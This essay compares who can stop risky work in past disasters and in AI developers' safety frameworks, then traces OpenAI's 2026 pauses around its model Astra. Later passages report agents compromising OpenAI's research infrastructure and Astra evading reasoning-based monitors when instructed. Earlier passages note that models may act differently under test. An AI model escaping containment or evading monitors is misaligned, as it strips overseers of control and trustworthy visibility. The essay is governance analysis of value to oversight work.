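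The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case of a sponsor following its committee's advice. Doctors had been giving drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, reasonably believing that this would prevent sudden deaths. The trial's sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, stopped testing two of the drugs in April 1989 on the monitoring committee's recommendation. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The committee could overturn what most specialists believed because the trial had a control group. It also helped that the sponsor was a public agency with no drug to sell.

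Rules fixed in advance can also end work that deserved to continue. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Seven months later the company announced that fuller data from one trial showed a benefit. The other trial still showed none, and experts disagreed strongly about what the two results meant.

An AI developer could copy two parts of this arrangement fairly easily. Its testers could report results to the safety group before the product team sees them, and it could write down before testing which results would trigger a pause. Writing down the triggers in advance matters more when a team tests a model repeatedly and is tempted to stop at the first reassuring score.

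### Boeing: a board that did not ask

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor wrongly pushed the nose down. Between the crashes, the aircraft stayed in service by default. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, told airlines to instruct pilots on how to respond while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

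Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed. There had been no trial, so the court assumed the shareholders' detailed allegations were true. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular time for discussing it, and that nothing required management to report safety problems to the directors, who relied on what the chief executive chose to tell them. They also alleged that the board held its first call about the Indonesian crash more than three weeks afterwards and made attendance optional. The ruling was based on the directors' general duty to oversee the company's central risks. The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

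Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, testified to Congress that in the summer of 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to shut down the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson wrote to the chief executive that December and to the board in February 2019, about eight months after his first warning. Investigators blamed the crashes chiefly on the software's design and on how Boeing and the regulator had assessed it, so halting production might well not have prevented either crash.

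Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. On its advisers' recommendation, the company also set up a central safety organisation and had engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. These changes resemble what the Columbia investigators wanted, but they did not prevent a panel from blowing out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, after workers had failed to reinstall the bolts that held it. The following month, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety culture. A committee can require mechanics and engineers to report problems, but it takes longer to persuade them that such reports are welcome.

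### Deepwater Horizon: a power that everybody had

Oil companies often give every worker stop-work authority. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and employed most of its crew, while BP controlled the well. Transocean's rules gave everyone on board both the right and the duty to halt unsafe work.

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. They reduced the pressure inside the well and watched to see whether it rose again. It rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant the seal had failed. Some of those present were uneasy. According to the presidential commission on the spill, the group eventually accepted a colleague's explanation that a "bladder effect" was distorting the reading, and a second pipe that showed no flow reassured them. The work went on, and within two hours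 the well blew out, killing eleven men.

Nobody used the power to stop work, and fear was probably only part of the reason. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, about 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. But the people running the test seem to have believed the well was safe. Neither company had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and federal rules did not require one. The right to stop work because of danger is little use to people who have just heard a plausible explanation of why there is none. A written rule that work could not continue until the pressure stayed at zero would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead.

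Workers probably use their power to stop unsafe work less often than companies assume, although good counts are scarce. In 2011 the RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm, published a survey in which more than 2,600 workers said they stepped in about two times out of five when they saw something unsafe. The firm sells training in how to speak up, and the figure depends on workers' memories. It includes both quiet words with colleagues and formal stoppages, so it does not show how often people halt a whole operation.

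Federal regulators later required tests like the one the crew had misread. A 2013 rule also required offshore operators to grant stop-work authority. Everyone must be able, without fear of reprisal, to stop work that creates an imminent danger, and others must comply at once. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed. One worker can therefore start a restraint but cannot prolong it, much like the arrangement that works best in the formal models when a short halt does little harm.

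### The cases compared

| Case | Who could propose a stop | Who decided | Default | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers and managers | Thiokol's and Marshall's managers; top officials never heard the objection | Launch | Shuttle and crew lost | Headquarters safety office with little control over money or staff |
| Columbia, 2003 | Any employee, on paper | Shuttle programme managers | Treat the foam strike as harmless | Shuttle and crew lost | Technical authority outside the programmes |
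| Heart-drug trial, 1989 | Monitoring committee | Public sponsor | Continue the trial | Sponsor stopped testing two drugs | Doctors largely gave up using them after heart attacks |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Employees, regulators | Boeing's executives and regulators | Keep flying | Second crash, then grounding | Board safety committee; engineers report to chief engineer |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Anyone on the rig | BP's and Transocean's leaders on board | Continue the work | Blowout, eleven deaths | Mandatory pressure tests and stop-work authority |

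In all four disasters, someone had the right to object, but work would continue unless an objection succeeded. The heart-drug trial had the same default and ended well. A default of continuing may be tolerable if an independent body is already checking for problems and knows which findings would make it act. The table is not enough evidence to settle this, because one successful trial and four notorious failures are hardly a fair sample.

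### How far the cases carry over to AI

The hazards in these industries were better understood than those of frontier models. Engineers could examine scorched O-rings from earlier flights, and a trial committee can count deaths in two groups of patients. An AI developer must use indirect tests to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and it has no history of such attacks to calibrate those tests against. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

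The difference in data between spaceflight and AI development is smaller than it may seem. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and its managers took those successes as proof of a safety margin that did not exist. A developer could make the same mistake after twenty uneventful releases. Airlines and drug trials are a weaker match because they involve thousands of flights or patients, from which regulators can estimate a rate of harm.

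Outside regulators matter too. The FDA can halt a trial even if the sponsor and its committee both want to continue, and aviation authorities can ground a fleet. AI developers face far less outside regulation, so more depends on their internal procedures. NASA is the closest parallel, since it largely regulated its own launches. It repeatedly had trouble keeping safety staff independent, which is a bad sign for companies that also have shareholders, although NASA was under outside pressure too, from Congress.

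The crew of the Deepwater Horizon carried on while risking their own lives, so personal danger does not always make people stop. An AI researcher who lets a dangerous model through, by contrast, will probably go home unharmed. But pausing a training run is often easier than interrupting work on a live well, because engineers can save the model's state and restart from it later. A company can also withdraw a model from a public service, but once outsiders hold the weights, the release is as irreversible as a rocket launch.

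Procedures for handling disagreement probably transfer best to AI developers, because they do not require measuring the hazard precisely. A company can send a withdrawn objection to its board, or take the power to grant waivers away from a product team, whether the danger is a rubber seal stiffened by cold or a model that writes malicious code. Clinical trials' stopping boundaries transfer less well, because their error rates come from repeated measurements with a known statistical distribution. A developer that applied a trial's p-values to a single capability test would appear rigorous without controlling its error rate.

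## The written rules of AI developers

NASA's rules named the officials who had to approve a launch. Some of the safety frameworks that AI developers have published since 2023 also name the people who decide, while others don't make clear who does.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most specific about who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Anthropic's policy has two roles that OpenAI's framework lacks. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who can elect directors.

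| Question | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Internal experts draft a risk report |
| Who approves? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one special case also the board and the Trust |
| Who may reverse the decision? | Board | No procedure given |
| Who appoints the proposers? | Chief executive or a delegate | Not stated |
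| Who may amend the rules? | Chief executive or a delegate, after the group's recommendation | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust |

### OpenAI: the group recommends and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

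Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

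OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. It also cannot delay a decision, or "filibuster" in OpenAI's word, because leadership may decide without its participation. The chief executive can proceed even if the group still advises against it. In the Challenger case, by contrast, Thiokol's managers had to change their recommendation for the launch to go ahead.

The group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and a model outside the framework needs no safeguards report. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

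OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one year at a time, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes final decisions on the group's behalf. Chinese directors who could still be reappointed dissented somewhat less than colleagues voting on the same proposal, and members of this group face that pressure every year. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrules the group can't count on keeping that secret.

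The board's power to reverse a decision is weaker than a power to approve it. If the directors do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands, and no rule requires the company to wait for them before a release. A director who wants to stop a launch has to hear about it, get it onto the agenda and win a vote in time. A reversal after the launch may come too late, particularly if the company has published the model's weights.

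Amendments go through the same approval process as releases, so a chief executive who finds a threshold inconvenient can change it instead of approving an exception. One clause already permits weaker safeguards if OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Under the framework, OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself.

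### What the first version did differently

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, set up the Safety Advisory Group and a Preparedness team, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. The team was to test the limits of frontier models and write up the results, according to the passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems* reports that recommendations went to the leadership and the board at the same time, and that the board could override the leadership.

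Version 2 keeps the board's right to reverse decisions but drops the simultaneous report. The Safety and Security Committee is to have "visibility into processes" and can require further information. A committee that receives every recommendation finds out when the chief executive has departed from one, but under Version 2 the committee must first suspect that something is wrong and then ask. In the minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, Israeli boards asked for more information on only 8% of items.

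OpenAI also changed what the group has to judge. Under the beta version, the company repeated its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place and could not release the model if the risk still rated high. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and has the group assess each safeguard instead. This is probably better engineering, since a model trained to refuse can do badly on a weapons test and still help a persistent user. But a director can check a test score more easily than an overall judgement that the safeguards are good enough, so the new method gives more influence to those who make that judgement.

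### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices and advise the full board. Its members were Sam Altman, three other directors and five employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine seats.

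In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman and the OpenAI employees who had been members left the committee. OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board would oversee launches and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

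That announcement goes further than the framework OpenAI published seven months later. Version 2 gives the committee the right to review and the board the right to reverse, but it doesn't mention delaying a release. The announcement is ambiguous about whether the committee can order a delay alone or needs the full board. OpenAI's 2025 terms with two state attorneys general also deal with the committee's powers. The committee is much more independent than it was in May 2024, but it still learns about a new model mainly from the executives who want to release it.

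### Whether version 2 is still in force

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document applies to smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Under it, a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but the passage doesn't specify who approves it. The document is clearer about who may suggest changes to the rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, they include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

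OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was by then preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It does not appear to have published one by early December, so version 2 still seems to be in force.

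The delay matters because version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company can thus end the halt by writing that standard, and the chief executive presumably has the final say on its content.

### Anthropic: two signatures and a trust

Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its measures to reduce them. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and release can go ahead. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust only after they have approved the report. Directors who disagree would have to use their ordinary powers over the chief executive.

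The directors do receive the criticism itself, unlike NASA's senior officials before the Challenger launch. Anthropic also has to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the published version. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a lot of power but doesn't specify how the officer is appointed or who can dismiss them. The officer approves relevant decisions on development and release, proposes amendments, investigates complaints and settles questions of interpretation. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, the job combines proposing, approving and monitoring, although the chief executive shares some of the decisions.

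Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees who had no financial interest in the company, and planned for them to elect a majority of the board within four years. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Because the trustees have no money at stake, how closely they oversee the company depends on their conscience and the information they receive. In April 2026, Anthropic improved their access to information by promising them regular briefings and letting them order an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

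The special case in the table arises when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, its term for the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes board and Trust approval as necessary when a decision rests partly on this argument. Under version 3.4 of the policy, partial reliance obliges Anthropic to publish extra analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing, but the board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the argument plays a major role. The policy doesn't assign anyone to decide whether its role is major. In practice, the people who draft and approve the report judge this first, and they can avoid a vote by resting their case on something else.

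Anthropic can start using a new model internally before its next report. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed before, and the next report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. These reviews are monitoring in Fama and Jensen's sense, and they may improve later decisions, but the model will already have been in use for weeks.

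### How Anthropic's rules have changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and several revisions affected who checks what. In October 2024 it dropped advance board approval of its tests because the most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that its latest round of testing had finished three days past the original policy's three-month limit. The October revision extended the limit to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed and less informative tests, which is plausible, but the example shows how a company can stop being in breach of a rule by relaxing it.

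In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one level of its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a set of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

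Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that would coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and the company did so in November.

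Anthropic's amendment procedure should have required the board's approval for the February revision, but only consultation with the Trust. The policy's changelog records neither the directors' votes nor the trustees' advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees supported the most important change to a policy they help oversee.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that public safety depends on the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

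One objection is that a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are racing ahead, and the revision releases Anthropic from its pledge in just that case. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each will stop only if it sees the other stop. Both may then continue indefinitely, and each can give the other as its reason. A company that stops first at least shows that a pause is possible, and gives regulators and the competitor's employees an example to cite. A second objection is that employees and outsiders may put less trust in Anthropic's remaining promises, because it removed this one before it had ever led to the kind of pause it described.

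Anthropic could answer that a promise nobody expects it to keep is worth very little, and that changing it openly in advance is better than breaking it under pressure. The revision also brought more disclosure. GovAI points out that risk reports let Anthropic say publicly that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning is useful only to the extent that others act on it, whereas the pledge, had Anthropic honoured it, would not have depended on anyone else.

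The revision also changed who can approve going ahead without adequate safeguards. Before February, the board would have had to amend the policy first. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it based on a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Trust must also approve, whereas previously it only had a right to be consulted.

### Other developers

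Most other frameworks are less specific. METR compared three early policies and found that all three included an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The 2025 frameworks of five other developers differ mainly in how clearly they identify who decides. Some of the companies may have revised theirs since.

| Developer | Who reviews or recommends | Who approves a risky release |
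|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and write a recommendation | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Nobody named |
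| G42 | A Frontier AI Governance Board made up of company officers | Not clearly named |

Microsoft's arrangement is the closest to OpenAI's, because staff recommend and executives decide. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The February 2025 version of its framework gave examples of bodies that might review the company's response to a model reaching such a level, including an internal AGI Safety Council. It did not make clear which body would decide on a given model, or whether the people in charge of the product sat on that body. G42's governance board consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its general counsel and two other managers, so it is an internal safety group despite its name.

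None of the five frameworks gives the company's board of directors the job of approving a particular release, though directors could still intervene under company law. xAI's numerical limit on harmful answers requires less judgment than the other companies' rules, which may be why xAI saw less need to name someone to decide. That works only as long as nobody disputes the test.

### From "continue" to "justify"

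Under OpenAI's version 2, employees can keep training a model without special approval until it reaches the Critical level or looks likely to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The run would stop by default unless someone wrote the documentation, so the people who want to continue would bear the burden of proof.

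OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. It was still writing the framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. The safety case covers the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the systems that monitor it. A colleague looks for weaknesses and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee has access to the documents, and auditors get enough access to check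 them, but Bu does not mention a vote for either.

This gives the head of safety a power over training that the Safety Advisory Group has never had over releases. If three independent reviewers each have the error rates assumed in the earlier example (80% of dangerous cases caught, 20% of safe ones wrongly stopped), their combined vetoes will stop 99% of dangerous runs and 49% of safe ones. Three executives who read the same safety case and work for the same chief executive are less independent than this assumes, so the real effect will be smaller.

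One of the three may also have a stake in the run. The senior leaders responsible for a training run, such as the head of research, would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The same person could therefore be responsible for the proposal and vote on it. Fama and Jensen's principle allows this if someone else must also agree. Accountability for accidents may make a head of research more careful, though missing a deadline usually affects a career sooner.

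The guidelines also change a smaller default, so that a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. An engineer who misses an alert overnight would cause a short delay, and nobody would need the courage to stop an expensive run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

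The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether the guidelines would be enough, but he thought they would put the industry far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 apply a similar default to the whole life of a model. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI is much less definite about who answers that question. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. In a legal document, "may" would make both steps optional. OpenAI may have been writing loosely, but a reader can't tell which releases the committee must see.

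### What the rules leave open about ratification

OpenAI has not reconciled its documents. Under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive makes all final decisions, while under the training guidelines each of several senior leaders can stop a run. It is unclear from either Chinese account whether the chief executive may overrule a veto. If the chief executive may, the veto is closer to a strong recommendation. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, but its policy has no rule for disagreements between them. Holding the model back until both agree would be natural and would give the officer a veto, but the chief executive could also claim the final say by seniority.

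Ending a restraint gets even less attention than starting one. Neither company's framework has a separate procedure for lifting a pause, so the people who imposed it, or their superiors, can presumably lift it on whatever evidence satisfies them. The frameworks also don't give ordinary employees the authority to stop work that Transocean gave everyone on the Deepwater Horizon. OpenAI's framework allows a fast-track review by the Safety Advisory Group in an emergency. The group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership, so the employee who first notices the danger has to persuade the chair or someone in the leadership.

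OpenAI's latest proposal would extend the duty of justification to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, so the company that wants to pass a limit would also measure whether it has reached one. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments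 would play.

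## Records of restraints that AI developers imposed

When developers announce a pause, they usually write as "we" and give the date and the reason, but they seldom say who asked for the pause or who could have refused it. Some of the best-documented disputes between named people date from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI's arrangements for approving new models broke down.

### OpenAI up to November 2023

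OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to clear new models before either company gave them to users. Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* describes three occasions when the joint board had not given clearance or executives gave conflicting accounts of its role. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. At about that time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the joint board had cleared the test. Nobody mentioned the test during a long OpenAI board meeting, and the directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them afterward. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department saw no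 need for the joint board to review GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's top lawyer told her he did not know where Altman had got that idea.

Toner later voted to dismiss Altman and Murati supplied evidence against him, so their accounts warrant some caution. The evidence for the Indian test is stronger. Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed to the *New York Times* in 2024 that it had run the test before the joint board's review. The board approved it afterwards.

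Approval given after the fact is a form of monitoring and can't restrain anything. Apparently a launch could go ahead without the joint board's approval, so nothing stopped a team that never asked for it. OpenAI's own directors seem to have had no routine way of finding out about a launch that the board hadn't approved.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and on 21 November the company announced his return. Toner and two others who had voted against him left the board. The board had formal authority to dismiss him but not real authority, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

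*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the dismissal made more people aware of concerns that OpenAI had strayed from its safety mission. But the dismissal is weak evidence about capability restraints, because the directors did not propose a pause or refuse a release. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees willing to leave over losing their chief executive and a share sale might accept a month's delay to one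 model without much complaint.

The OpenAI board's failed attempt to replace its chief executive in November 2023 affects restraints indirectly. If a chief executive ignores a board's veto, the board's last resort is to replace the chief executive, and OpenAI's staff have seen that this can fail.

### What the Safety and Security Committee is known to have done

Press reports have said that the board committee OpenAI set up the following year has the "final say" on releases. O'Brien writes that it has the authority to halt them. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision.

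OpenAI's own statements resolve most of this conflict. Its September 2024 announcement left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the full board. In an update on its voluntary commitments, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee itself "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The most natural reading is that leadership can release a model without a committee vote, but the committee has the final say if it objects and delays the release.

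Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, described this power more mildly in late 2025, when he told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Executives can refuse a request, and the committee would then have to ask the full board to overrule them. Kolter may have said "request" only to be polite. He also thought that OpenAI's new agreements with two state attorneys general largely confirmed the committee's existing powers.

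Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Very little about its work is therefore public. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which it released that September, but did not publish a vote. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about the committee in 2025, particularly if it could hire staff. He added that nobody yet knew whether its powers would have any effect in practice.

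OpenAI published four posts in August and early September 2026 about its new model, Astra, and the restraints around it. It did not mention the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group in any of them.

### OpenAI's first pause and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's first stop of that summer was an emergency measure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It responded by shutting down the container service it used for training and suspending research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the suspended jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In its August account, OpenAI did not name the person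 who ordered the shutdown.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the pause to late July. The public got a hint of it in early August, when Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

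OpenAI disclosed on the same day that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training jobs continued. Altman defended the decision on X, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the president, Greg Brockman, also posted about it. One would expect these three to approve such a pause, but it is unclear from the announcements who first asked for it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes the pause to two events, the Hugging Face breach and a discovery about Astra on 7 August. Only the breach fits the dates, because the pause began in July. The August discovery may have helped keep the largest run on hold.

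After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based this conclusion on the test results and the opinions of experts it did not name. It responded the next day by announcing a pause on internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

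This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to using an if-then commitment as intended. A test result suggested that the model had reached a threshold the company had set years earlier, and OpenAI restrained the model within a day. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI announced the pause and the new controls in the same post, and it paused only the work that didn't meet those controls. Whether this satisfied the framework's rule on halting development depends on whether the controls were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

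### How the August restraints ended

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, so it seems to have judged runs separately.

On 1 September, OpenAI also announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported what Amelia Glaese, a vice-president overseeing safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters about the model. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It replaced its earlier pause on development with a limit on access, giving only a small group of testers the most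 advanced cyber abilities.

Much of the evidence that OpenAI published favoured the release. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

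Another reason for caution was that, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The monitors work partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there than its predecessor did. Monitoring was one of the protections that OpenAI cited in support of the release. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely to break safety rules in the first place, and that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had asked the model to evade the monitors.

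A careful reviewer could have accepted that argument or asked for another month of work. OpenAI's posts do not reveal what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who made the decision or whether anyone dissented.

While preparing Astra, OpenAI introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees may use it. This changed the default, so someone who is worried about using a new model internally does not have to get the work stopped.

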